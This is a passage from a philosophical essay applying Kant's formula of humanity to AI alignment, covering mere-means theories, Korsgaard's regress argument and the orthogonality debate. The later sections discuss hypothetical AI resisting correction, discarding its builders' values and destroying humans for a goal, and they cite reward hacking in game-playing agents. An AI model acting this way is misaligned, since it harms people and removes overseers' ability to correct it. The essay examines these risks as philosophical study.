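| Sharing the end | Wronged | Not wronged, unless their aims compete | Not wronged |
| Kerstein's combination | Wronged | Not wronged | Not wronged |

Only Kerstein's combination handles all three cases without difficulty, but it is a sufficient condition, not a complete account, and an agent that meets it may still be doing wrong. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she will be his personal slave. She understands the offer and can refuse it. Anyone who thinks he would still be using her merely as a means needs more than consent to explain why. A machine that treats a signed agreement as settling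 the question also needs more than consent.

Fahmy thinks the example of the false promise has misled people. The lender can release the borrower from the duty that governs borrowing, so consent matters a great deal there. Other duties, such as the duty to rescue an unconscious jogger or a duty not to degrade someone who is willing to be degraded, do not depend on consent. Fahmy proposes that an agent uses someone merely as a means if it uses them and thereby violates a duty that it owes them. This test handles the case of the jogger and, plausibly, that of the rich man, but we need to know our duties before we can apply it. Fahmy accepts this and derives the duties from the other half of Kant's formula, the command to treat humanity as an end. For a programmer, however, the test cannot replace a list of duties.

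### Parfit's gangster

Derek Parfit took the word "merely" literally. On his rough definition, we treat people merely as means when we use them, regard them as tools, ignore their well-being and moral claims, and are ready to treat them in whatever way best serves our aims. He imagined a gangster who sees a barista this way, orders a coffee, pays for it and leaves. If Parfit's definition is right, the gangster has treated the barista merely as a means and Kant's prohibition condemns the purchase, even though he doesn't seem to have done anything wrong to her.

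But Parfit's definition does not fit Kant's own example. A borrower might lie to a lender and still have some concern for him. Perhaps he would not have lied if the loss were likely to bankrupt the lender, and he would certainly not murder the lender's family. This borrower doesn't regard the lender as a mere tool, so on Parfit's definition he does not treat the lender merely as a means, though Kant plainly thought he did.

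Kleingeld points out that Kant's German verb means "use", and that the familiar wording with "treat" comes from influential English translations. So someone who regards the barista as a tool but never deals with her does not break the prohibition. The gangster does deal with her, and he has no principle of using her only with her consent. Kleingeld's account therefore seems to imply that he uses her merely as a means. Kleingeld can accept this, because she thinks the formula governs how people act. Buying coffee is permissible, but the gangster does it on a faulty principle.

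The fault might instead lie only in the gangster's attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a salesman who threatens to reveal that his office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him sales leads. Everyone in the office already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads anyway. She takes the threat for a bad joke and gives him the leads. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, one might argue that the salesman shows a faulty attitude but does nothing wrong, and a defender of Parfit could say the same about the gangster.

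Whether the gangster's purchase is wrong may depend partly on how we use the word "wrong", but his attitude would matter to anyone building a machine. He resembles the borrowing agent that was honest only while honesty served its goals. The barista has no complaint about today's purchase, but she would be in danger if robbing her ever became the easiest way for him to get what he wanted. A developer who tests only whether a machine behaves well in ordinary cases will not detect this kind of danger.

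Parfit also suggested that an agent does not use people merely as means if it uses them only in ways to which they could rationally consent, meaning that they would have sufficient reasons to agree. He thought that people often have sufficient reason either to protect themselves or to accept a sacrifice that does more good overall. Suppose a bystander can stop a runaway train from killing five people only by opening a trapdoor and dropping a man in front of it. The man has strong reasons to refuse, but perhaps also sufficient reasons to consent, and if so the bystander does not use him merely as a means. The same reasoning could excuse a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for his organs while the patient begs for his life. Kleingeld notes that Kant never allows killing or theft on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed, and most Kantians reject Parfit's proposal. A machine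 that followed it could override anyone's refusal if it found sufficient reasons for them to consent.

### Helping people with their ends

An agent that never uses anybody can still fail to treat people as ends. Someone who never helps others, and so leaves a swimmer to drown, isn't using the swimmer but fails to treat the swimmer as an end. Kleingeld reaches a similar conclusion about a mine owner whose chemicals poison a neighbour's well. If the owner deliberately treated her land as a free dump, he used her merely as a means. If he was indifferent to what happened to her, he didn't use her, but he failed to promote the humanity in her as an end.

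*The Use of the Formula of Humanity* argues that Kleingeld's emphasis on "use" creates a problem because the verb governs the whole of Kant's sentence, including the part about treating people as ends. If the sentence covers only people we are using, we owe the swimmer nothing under it. Kleingeld replies that "using" applies only to the prohibition at the end of the formula. She allows that "treating" may be a better word for the attitude Kant wants us to have towards everyone.

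The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the positive requirement by comparing it to the aim of becoming a pianist. Someone with this aim does not just produce a result and stop, because playing and practising are part of being a pianist. Similarly, an agent furthers another person's humanity by helping with projects that person has willingly taken on. This can go well beyond non-interference. If I walk past a neighbour who is struggling to carry a piano up the stairs, I don't violate her humanity, but I do nothing to further it.

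In *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*, Richard Dean gives a two-step argument for the duty to help. The duty to help people whose lives or powers of reason are in danger follows fairly directly from the argument for Kant's principle, because we must not sacrifice a rational will to our own desires. The duty to help with ordinary projects depends on *Achtung*, the feeling of respect. Recognising another person's worth weakens my tendency to think my own purposes are uniquely important. If her choices make her ends worth pursuing, I should give them some weight in what I do.

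The duty to help others leaves latitude because the helper is an end too. Dean says the duty requires some aid, as long as giving it does not interfere too much with the helper's own ends. Bader uses this latitude to argue against treating humanity as a value to promote. If humanity were such a value, we would have to help whenever we could and could never simply pursue our own happiness. We would also have no reason to focus on people in need, as Kant does, since fulfilling a rich man's wish for a better yacht would promote the same value.

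Bader goes further and argues that no single value could support both respect and help. In his view, we respect things that already exist, such as persons, and promote states of affairs that do not exist yet, and nothing can belong to both groups. He is right about the distinction, but one attitude can still lead to both kinds of conduct. I can respect my neighbour, who exists, and for that reason help her move her piano to the third floor, which promotes a state of affairs that does not exist yet.

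Latitude to decline to help is harder to justify for machines than for people. A person may decline to help a stranger because she is tired or wants to practise the violin. A chatbot does not get tired, and if it has no projects of its own, it seems to have no excuse for ever declining. Without some other limit, a duty to help could make it meddle constantly in people's lives. That limit comes partly from the people it wants to help and partly from the people whose money, time and property it usually works with, since it needs their permission to use these for a third person.

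The people we help have ends of their own, and the duty is to further those ends, not ones we would have chosen for them. Theunissen puts the underlying idea in everyday terms, saying that we should engage with people in a way that recognises that they can make up their own minds. Kant says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that, apart from young children and the insane, I can benefit people only according to their idea of happiness, not mine. Suppose a woman asks a financial program to help her save for a year of sailing. If the program quietly moves the money into a pension because she will be glad of it later, it makes her better off by its own standards but replaces her end with another. It may warn her that the year will be expensive. If she still wants to go, it should help her plan the trip or openly decline.

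Indifference and paternalism both fail to take a person's own ends seriously. An indifferent agent gives them no weight, while a paternalistic one overrides them for the person's good. The duty to help covers only permissible ends, so it does not extend to the false promise that the man in distress wants to make to the lender. But his underlying aim, getting through a financial crisis, is permissible. A chatbot that valued both him and the lender would refuse to write the lie and offer to help him ask for a gift, a longer repayment period or emergency support. He could decline all of this help.

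It is less clear whether the chatbot should warn the lender. The lender also has ends, and a warning would protect one of them. But a wide duty does not require every possible act of help, and a system that reported its users to third parties would harm those users whenever it mistook a joke or a piece of fiction for a real plan. If the lender asked the chatbot whether the borrower meant to repay, it could decline to answer but must not lie.

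### Dignity and the numbers

Kant's claim that dignity is beyond price makes it fairly easy to judge trades of dignity for material gain. As Dean puts it, no material reward can justify treating rational nature inappropriately. A factory owner may not knowingly poison a worker to save money, whether a thousand dollars or a billion. The claim's implications are much less obvious when there are people on both sides of the trade.

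"Beyond price" could mean that each person has infinite value, so that no quantity of goods could equal one person. But five times infinity is no larger than infinity, so the five hostages together would be worth no more than the clerk. An agent would then have no reason to save five people instead of one, even when it could do so without harming anybody. A more sensible reading ranks persons above things but lets us compare persons with one another. Five then count for more than one, and the agent would again kill the clerk. Bader argues more generally that a theory of value can at best rule out trading people for things. It can't rule out trading people for other people, because dignity would be commensurable with itself.

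Treating dignity as a status, as Bader does, explains why the agent may not kill the clerk, but it seems to imply that the number of people at stake doesn't matter. If the tide is rising and a lifeboat can reach either a rock with one person stranded on it or a rock with five, but not both, most people think the crew should go to the five. Can someone who refuses to add people up agree?

Rescuing the five breaks no prohibition, whether or not it is required. If the crew goes to them, the person on the other rock dies, but the rescue would have gone just as well if she had not been there. Dropping the man above the railway, however, saves five people only because his body stops the train. So an agent can consistently save the five from drowning and refuse to drop the man, even though each action would save five people and leave one dead.

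The philosopher John Taurek denied that a rescue crew able to save either five people or one must save the five. He thought that nobody suffers the combined loss of five deaths, since each person loses only one life, and that tossing a coin would show equal concern for all six. Each would have a one in two chance, and the crew would save three people on average. Other philosophers prefer a lottery weighted by numbers, which would give the five a five in six chance of rescue and the lone person one in six. It would save about 4.3 people on average. Going straight to the five saves five for certain but gives the lone person no chance.

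Another argument for saving the five does not depend on adding up lives. With one person on each rock, their claims would balance, and tossing a coin would be fair. If four more people were on one rock and the crew still tossed a coin, the four would make no difference to its decision, and each of them could complain that the crew had given his or her claim no weight. The argument is not conclusive, since Taurek's coin does give each of them a chance, but it shows that a Kantian can count people in a rescue without regarding them as interchangeable.

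Equal status does not require identical treatment in other respects either. Kerstein argued that if respect for humanity were the only standard, doctors could not favour a younger patient over an older one for a scarce drug without implying that the older patient was worth less. According to a review of his book *How to Treat Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, however, we respect a person with a whole life, and death may frustrate more of a young person's plans. Doctors could therefore give some preference to the young while regarding both patients as equals. A hospital program that did the same would need to record this reason correctly, because a score labelled "value of patient" would misstate it.

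The prohibition on using people merely as means is hardest to defend when a great many lives are at stake. Suppose the only way to save a million people from a nuclear attack is to use one person without giving them any chance to refuse. Kant's principle would forbid this, because it allows no exceptions. Kerstein thinks using someone merely as a means is always wrong *pro tanto*, which means there is always a strong moral reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh that one. The reviewer regards this as a major departure from Kant, for whom humanity was supposed to support a special kind of obligation, not just strong reasons to be weighed against others.

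It is hard to believe that a person should let a million die, and Kerstein's position has the advantage of not requiring it. But the position is less safe in a machine than in a moral theory. Someone would have to say how many lives justify an exception, and how certain the machine must be that they are at stake. Anyone who wanted the machine to kill the clerk would then only need to persuade it that a large enough catastrophe was coming.

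## Whether reason alone leads an agent to value humanity

Calling people ends in themselves does not explain why anyone should treat them well. Theunissen points out that if the phrase is shorthand for certain requirements, then "respect people because they are ends in themselves" just means "respect people because you must respect them". On Theunissen's reading, Kant's explanation is that human beings have absolute value, a worth that does not derive from their relation to anything else, like a jewel that shines by itself. Someone who doesn't already see that worth will want an argument for it.

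Christine Korsgaard has given the best-known argument that reason alone leads an agent to value humanity. She tries to show that anyone who acts for reasons already values humanity, whether they realise it or not, so people who treat others as mere tools act against a value they already hold. If she is right, a machine that acted for reasons would also be committed to valuing humanity. Otherwise, its builders must find another source for that value.

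### The regress argument

Korsgaard first published the argument in 1986 and has revised it several times. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A rational agent takes the ends it pursues to be good.
2. Those ends are not good in themselves, but only on some condition.
3. Tracing that condition back leads to the agent's own power of rational choice.
4. The agent must therefore value that power in itself.
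5. Since others have the same power, the agent must value it in everyone.

Philosophers call this a regress argument because the agent keeps asking what makes its end good until it reaches something that needs no further condition. In Kahn's example, I decide to eat a piece of chocolate, so I take eating it to be good. It is good partly because I want it, but wanting is not enough, since a man with gout may want red meat that will make him ill. Eating the chocolate must also add to my happiness. Korsgaard follows Kant in thinking that happiness is good only when the person deserves it, which requires a good will. She regards a good will as the power of rational choice working as it should, and the regress stops there.

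Philosophers have challenged every step of the argument. Korsgaard defends the opening claim by saying that we take ourselves to be guided by reason when we act, and that reason pursues what is good. Kahn notes that this implies that people who say they don't care that their ends are bad must be confused or lying. A smoker who lights up while calling smoking a stupid habit seems to be neither. Perhaps the smoker sees something good in the cigarette, such as pleasure, without judging it good overall. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it is too weak for Korsgaard's purpose. If I think a piece of chocolate is merely good for me, I have no reason to look for something that makes it good from everyone's point of view.

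Moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks, deny that the goodness of all our ends depends on us. They may say that relief from pain is good whether or not anybody chooses it. Korsgaard replies that even if such values existed, we could not detect them, and that we can rely only on the fact that some things are good or bad for us. Realists can answer that the badness of severe pain is about as easy to detect as anything we know.

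The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni objects to tracing goodness back to choice. According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan, 2025), he thinks Korsgaard confuses what valuing is with what makes things valuable. Even if valuing chocolate means reflecting on eating it and endorsing that, it doesn't follow that my endorsement makes the chocolate good, and most people would say its taste does.

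### Whether the source of value must be valuable

Even if my power of choice makes my ends good, Rae Langton doubts that the power itself must be good. She observes that war can produce good poets and chicken manure can produce good roses. Similarly, a painter can make a wall blue without being blue.

Paul Guyer raises a related problem. Even if I cannot be a rational agent without valuing my own rationality, why should I care about being a rational agent? Any reason I give will invite the same question, unless I reach something that is simply valuable. Guyer thinks freedom is such a thing. On his reading of Kant, freedom has absolute value, which we discover rather than create.

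Langton also finds a paradox in Korsgaard's position. Human beings are supposed to have unconditional worth, yet Korsgaard has written that all value, including the value of humanity, comes from our conferring it. Erkan gives the example of a woman so depressed that she values nothing, including herself. On Korsgaard's view, nothing is valuable for her, and a world of only such people would contain no value. Most of us would say that the woman is wrong about herself, and that this is why somebody should help her.

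Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, gives up the claim that whatever makes other things valuable must itself be valuable. She now starts from what it means to value a person, which is to give weight to that person's choices and interests. If I care about a friend, for example, I treat her exam as important because it is important to her. When I act on my own interests just because they are mine, I treat them in the same way, and so I already value myself.

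This avoids Langton's objection, because manure does not care about the roses. It also changes what the argument is meant to prove, which is now that we cannot pursue our own interests without taking a certain attitude to ourselves. Korsgaard rejects the view that people have a property called value to which we then respond, and explains value in terms of valuing.

The new version covers fewer cases than it first appears to. It works well for the chocolate, which I eat for my own sake. But a mathematician may spend ten years on a proof because she thinks the theorem matters, and she might be glad if somebody else finished it first. She need not think the proof is worth having because of her own interests. The depressed woman does not act on her own interests at all, so the argument shows no inconsistency in her low opinion of herself.

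### From my humanity to yours

An agent that values its own power of choice might still ask why it should value anybody else's. Korsgaard accepts that this objection would be fair if humanity were just a valuable property, like intelligence. A person might protect their own intelligence by avoiding drugs that damage the brain, and improve it by solving mathematical problems, without caring whether others do the same.

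Korsgaard instead reads Kant as treating humanity as a *normative standing*, a status that gives whoever has it certain rights and powers. She compares it to citizenship. If I claim that I may vote here because I am a citizen, I cannot deny that you may too if you are a citizen. In the same way, she argues, if my humanity entitles me to treat my ends as good, your humanity entitles you to treat your ends as good.

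Kant describes rational beings as lawmakers in a "kingdom of ends", an ideal community whose members live under laws they all help to make. Korsgaard compares using force on someone to taking away their vote, and deceiving them to tampering with their ballot. In the case of the false promise, we could say that the lender votes for a loan and the borrower counts it as a vote for a gift. Duties to oneself are harder to explain this way, since getting drunk takes away nobody's vote. Korsgaard suggests that we should also value the role of lawmaker, and so should not be drunk when we vote.

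The comparison with citizenship is an improvement. Anyone who claims a right on some general ground must grant it to everyone else who meets the same condition. But an egoist need not claim a right. He can say that he wants the chocolate and is going to get it, and that its being good for him obliges nobody else to do anything. He can agree that your ends matter to you just as his matter to him. Consistency then requires him to accept that each person has reason to pursue their own ends, but not to help you with yours or keep out of your way.

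Korsgaard would answer that we do make claims on one another. When we choose an end, we expect other people not to interfere, and even to help us if we are in need. Most people do expect this and feel wronged when somebody cheats them. But a burglar might fit strong locks to his own front door and, if another burglar got in, blame the locksmith rather than the burglar. He plans around other people as he plans around the weather, without making any demands on them.

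Korsgaard adds that an agent makes laws for its own future self. If I decide to write a book, I commit myself to working on it even on days when I would rather do something else, and I can escape the commitment only by deciding that the book is no longer worth writing. The burglar presumably binds himself this way too, since otherwise he would never finish a job. But a law he makes for himself does not yet oblige him to anyone else.

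Guyer identifies the same gap. Tracing value back to the agent's power to create it may stop the regress, but it does not explain why the agent should create values that accommodate other people's. We could fill the gap by assuming that rational agents follow the moral law, but the argument was supposed to prove that they do. Guyer avoids the problem by holding that freedom is valuable in itself, and therefore as valuable in you as in me. On this view, however, an egoist who denies this is mistaken about what is valuable but does not contradict himself.

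Other Kantians begin with more than one person. Sangiovanni describes a group who hold that when we justify ourselves to others, we presuppose that they have the same authority as we do. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, considers the possibility that agency is social by nature, so that nobody could be an agent without recognising other agents and being recognised by them. The idea goes back at least to the German philosophers Johann Gottlieb Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel, who wrote after Kant. It would remove the egoist's starting point, since no agent could have a power of choice before recognising others. But an agent could recognise some people without recognising everyone. Slave-owners, for example, gave reasons to one another and respected one another's standing while denying it to the people they enslaved.

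Erkan's reconstruction of Korsgaard also relies on relations between people. It starts from Langton's suggestion that a person's value could be both conferred and intrinsic, because people confer it on themselves. Erkan argues that when I act for a reason, I treat it as holding in all similar circumstances. Erkan also argues that my reasons depend on a practical identity, an understanding of who I am that I could not form or maintain alone. On this account, values become objective when people who share such reasons recognise them in one another's actions.

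This is a reasonable account of how a community comes to share values, but it does not defeat the egoist. Erkan concludes that endorsing my own reasons is "consistent with" recognising the authority of other people's humanity. Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that I would be inconsistent if I endorsed my own reasons and did not recognise that authority. Erkan also accepts that the depressed woman could take her own life without violating any value she still holds. An artificial agent might be able to predict a community's values very accurately without having grown up in it or sharing any of them.

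### Declining to be an agent

Korsgaard's argument is a form of *constitutivism*, the attempt to derive the requirements of reason and morality from what it takes to be an agent. If you keep moving your rook diagonally, you have stopped playing chess, not merely played it badly. Constitutivists think that someone who consistently ignored the standards of agency would likewise stop being an agent.

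David Enoch objects that the rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play. He imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without whatever aim the constitutivist says all agents must have. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes the shmagent's reply to Korsgaard, who holds that this aim is to constitute oneself as a unified agent. The shmagent doesn't mind if its movements fail to count as actions, and asks "why should I be an agent?" If it needs a separate reason to be an agent, that reason cannot come from the rules of agency. Enoch could raise the same challenge against any other aim a constitutivist proposed.

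Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it includes every other activity, since anyone who plays chess, or decides to give it up, is acting as an agent. Second, no one can question agency from outside it. A chess player can stop playing and consider whether chess is worthwhile, but anyone who considers whether agency is worthwhile is weighing reasons, and so is still acting as an agent. Even a person contemplating suicide is looking for a good enough reason to leave agency, and so still accepts its standards. The shmagent's question is therefore self-defeating, because anyone who sincerely asks for a reason is already an agent.

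*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that nobody needs a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents.

Both replies may work against an opponent who argues. But Ferrero concedes that agency is "ontologically optional", meaning that there can be things that are not agents and are wholly indifferent to agency's standards. This matters to engineers, who might build a system that plans very well but never considers whether its goals are worth pursuing. Such a system would never raise the shmagent's question, so it could not defeat itself by asking it. Ferrero also leaves open whether anyone can derive specific moral principles from the nature of agency, so even a machine that could not escape being an agent might not have to respect the lender.

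### Being good for oneself

Theunissen argues, against Kant, that the foundations of ethics should include empirical facts about human beings and their circumstances, because we relate to one another as creatures with failings and vulnerabilities as well as reason. Kant wanted the foundations to be independent of such facts.

Theunissen proposes instead that people have value in the same way as other valuable things, by being good for someone. A coat has value because it is good for whoever wears it. People can be good for themselves because they can have final ends, and having final ends enables them to live lives that are good for them. Theunissen argues that this gives everyone reason not to destroy another person's capacity for final ends and to help others realise the ends they have.

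Theunissen's account is better than Korsgaard's on the case of the depressed woman. The woman may value nothing now, but she can still have a life that is good for her, and that is a reason to help her. The account also avoids the claim that our choices make things good. The egoist will ask, as he asked Korsgaard, why he should care about what is good for the woman. Theunissen must answer him too, but has not promised to do so from reason alone, so the answer can draw on facts about what human lives are like. A machine might know all these facts from reading a vast number of descriptions of human lives and still not care about them.

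### Hume, Kant and intelligent machines

David Hume held that a being could have any values, however rational it was. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers noted that this dispute could have enormous practical consequences in an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still better ones. If Kant was right and more intelligent beings are also more rational, Chalmers wrote, we can expect a "morality explosion" as well.

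Chalmers cautioned that an agent might be intelligent without being rational, or that Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume, but said he could not be certain.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, draws support from Hume but doesn't depend on him. Hume thought that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. Even if he was wrong, and certain moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an intelligent agent might have a stronger desire that overrode them, or might never form those beliefs. It might even lack anything corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

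Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. We may call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at working out how to get what he wants, and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, but an excellent planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

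Korsgaard and Bostrom could therefore both be right. Bostrom describes a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which takes apart human beings for materials. If the regress argument is sound and the machine is an agent of the relevant kind, the machine is irrational but no less dangerous.

Bostrom claims only that such combinations are possible, and his critics often argue that they are unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the usual disaster scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. In living things the two evolved together, since both serve survival and growth. That is a fair point about organisms, but engineers can train a system for purposes unrelated to its survival. Even if a value did come with intelligence in this way, it might be concern for one's own survival rather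 than respect for the lender.

### Convergence on the wrong values

In *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Tim Mulgan argues that the prospect of intelligent machines agreeing about values should not reassure those who expect it, though it usually does. He grants that a machine could be very good at achieving its goals without being rational in Kant's sense. But he thinks a machine can reliably benefit us only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals that someone can thwart or experiences that can be distressing. Such a machine would be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents.

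Mulgan warns that superintelligent machines might converge on a cosmic purpose to which human beings are irrelevant. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because it helps with almost any goal, and the machines might discover such a purpose while trying to understand the universe. A machine designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set us aside, and we could end up worse off than if we had never tried to make it rational in this way.

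Korsgaard's argument, if sound, would rule out the worst of this. She concludes that every rational agent must value rational beings. Most humans are rational beings, so machines that reached the same conclusion could not regard us as irrelevant. Mulgan's warning applies to people who expect machines to discover objective values but cannot say what those values are. We might also doubt his claim about understanding from the inside, since a doctor can relieve a kind of pain she has never felt.

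### Petersen's case for ethical superintelligence

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) uses premises that Bostrom accepts to argue that a superintelligent machine may well turn out ethical. He takes seriously Allan Gibbard's reply to Korsgaard that someone could be a perfectly coherent Caligula, a tyrant whose one aim is to maximise suffering, so he does not simply rely on her argument.

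Petersen begins with the difficulty of stating a goal. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long or if no paper remains for it to hold. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

It is hard to see how a machine could learn a final goal. A machine that changes its goal for no reason has not learned anything, but if it has a reason, the standard that supplied the reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. Petersen's solution is that a machine can fill in a vague goal by looking for the most coherent version, the one that fits best with its other goals and its beliefs about the world, much as people gradually work out what they really want.

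He then argues that coherence over time leads to concern for others. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays and so books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems less like one agent with odd tastes than like two agents in conflict. A coherent agent must be able to count on its future selves to cooperate.

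A program can copy itself or build a successor to carry on its work, which blurs the line between its future self and somebody else. Petersen thinks a coherent machine would therefore treat its own goals as part of a thread that runs forward into its successors. He adds that the thread also runs back to the people who built it. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, would make useful ones if it understood why its builders wanted them. Even if its designer were a mad scientist bent on revenge, her goals would belong to wider threads, and following these would lead the machine to consider everybody's goals. Petersen suggests that fitting all these goals together as well as possible just is ethical reasoning.

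The argument is weakest where it moves from the machine's goal back to its designers. A woman may understand why her parents wanted her to become a dentist, and may have relied on the education they paid for, without taking dentistry as her goal. Similarly, understanding where a goal came from gives a machine useful evidence about what its designers meant, but the machine will act on that evidence only if it already cares what they meant.

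Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument doesn't cover machines whose goals are simple enough for programmers to specify completely, such as making objects of one exact shape from one exact alloy. He says that if such a goal could drive a superintelligent machine, we would still be in serious trouble.

Petersen's premise that nobody can write down a complex goal in full has held up, since nobody codes the aims of a large language model. But his argument also requires the machine to settle its own goals by reasoning about what fits together, whereas training adjusts a model from outside and can give it dispositions it has never reasoned about.

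### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against two objections. The philosopher Peter Railton and others have suggested that moral and non-moral learning depend on each other, and that the cognitive deficits of psychopaths are evidence for this. If they are right, a machine that surpassed us at every other kind of thinking should also surpass us at moral thinking, and should see that paperclips are not worth a human life.

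Dung answers that orthogonality concerns goals, not moral ability. A superintelligent machine might write better ethics papers than any human and give excellent advice about what someone ought to do. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to follow its own advice. It could also reconsider its goal, but changing it would normally mean fewer paperclips.

People sometimes reconsider what they most want, which is a problem for Dung's view. He replies that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. He also suggests that humans and machines may differ in this respect. The first reply is hard to accept, since people have starved themselves for political causes, but the second may well be correct.

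Olle Häggström raises the other objection by combining two views in moral philosophy. Moral realists hold that there are objective moral truths. Strong moral internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If both are right, and we can know the moral truths, then a superintelligent machine would know them and be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

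*Against Coercion* (2026) expresses a similar hope. It holds that humans and machines have "a decent chance" of agreeing about values if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are. It claims no more than this because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them remain open questions.

Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and finds that it offers no protection. Internalists know that a professor of ethics might speak perfectly about duty and feel no inclination to do it. They say that such a person is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. So if a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies that the machine was insincere, but does not imply that it would stop.

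This seems right, and it applies to Korsgaard too. She holds that rational considerations motivate us "insofar as we are rational", which allows for a person or a machine that understands the regress argument and still lies to a lender.

Dung also offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn as much reward as it can and its developers decide what earns reward. They can choose almost anything, and the system may become extremely good at it. For example, systems trained to play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with an equally wide choice of rewards. If they couldn't, great ability would place some limits on goals, though nobody has shown that these limits would exclude cruelty.

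### What this means for developers

If Hume was right, developers cannot rely on a machine's intelligence to correct its goals. They have to give it a regard for persons before it is capable enough to resist correction.

If Kant was right, and intelligence brings rationality with it, developers would have less control. Chalmers points out that a more intelligent system might reject the values of its predecessors as irrational. That would be welcome if the old values were bad. However, a company that had trained its system to obey every instruction might find that later versions refused to write the false promise, and the effects of training the refusal away might not last.

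If, as Petersen argues, machines that have to work out their goals are more likely to consider other people's goals, then the most dangerous machine is one with a simple, exactly specified goal. Developers who believed him would avoid giving very capable systems such goals, even though precision usually seems like a virtue in engineering.

Developers cannot leave the motive out under any of these possibilities. Even a flawless version of the regress argument would show only what an agent ought to value. To predict what a trained system will value, we must also know that it is the kind of agent the argument describes and that it acts on its conclusions about what it ought to do. Developers would have to establish this separately for each system. Asking the system to recite the argument would not be enough, because it has probably read the argument and could just be repeating it.

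A sound argument for valuing humanity would still be useful once the machine had the motive. Sooner or later a user will tell it that caring about strangers is irrational, and that only its own goals, or the user's, matter. A machine that values the lender and can explain what is wrong with this reasoning is less likely to be talked into the lie.

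## Why valuing humanity serves as a standard for moral motivation

Developers who have to give a machine its motive need a way to judge the candidates. For each proposed final goal, they could ask whether an agent with that goal would treat people as an agent that valued humanity would. This comparison is useful even to someone who doubts that reason alone can establish the value of humanity. The standard also doesn't have to be attainable. *Kantian Fallibilist Ethics for AI alignment* compares a fully aligned world to Kant's kingdom of ends and concludes that such a world will remain a guiding ideal that nobody reaches.

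Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, comes closest to proposing such a standard by arguing that a machine meant to help people must respect their humanity. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) asked chatbots a question about Kant's ban on using people merely as means. In February 2024, Microsoft's Copilot correctly replied that, for Kant, using a person this way fails to respect their dignity. Such an answer shows that a model knows the principle, but the model might still not act on it.

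### The case for the standard

Valuing humanity as an end means valuing it for its own sake, so the borrowing agent that cares only about its firm's bank balance fails the test even in years when it pays every debt. The value also covers people who are of no use to the agent, such as a stranger with no money whom it will never meet again.

Valuing humanity also forbids deceit and manipulation, even when they would help the person deceived. A system that talks to millions of people will often face situations where a lie would work better than the truth, and many of those lies would be kind.

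Defenders of the principle say that it binds every rational agent. If they are right, developers who instil it are not simply passing on a local custom. Even if they are wrong, the principle still excludes the profit-seeking borrower, protects strangers who have no money, and rules out lies told out of kindness.

### The frightened patient

Wright describes a patient who refuses a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, even though she knows the treatment would serve her overall good. Suppose a machine helps manage her care. Depending on its final goal, it might encourage her honestly, lie to her about the pain, or accept her decision and say no more.

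An obedient machine drops the matter when a patient says no. This looks respectful, but it protects her only while she gives the orders. If the machine took its instructions from the hospital or an impatient son, the same motive would lead it to trick her if told to. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes following someone's literal instructions from following their intentions. Following intentions avoids the problem of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, but it doesn't help when the intention itself is bad.

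Obedience makes a machine easier to correct, but it would raise a different problem if the machine were a person. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that creating persons who subordinate themselves to human interests, even cheerfully, would be the ethical equivalent of creating a race of slaves.

Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) sets out three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes for machines. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it should initially be uncertain what they are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

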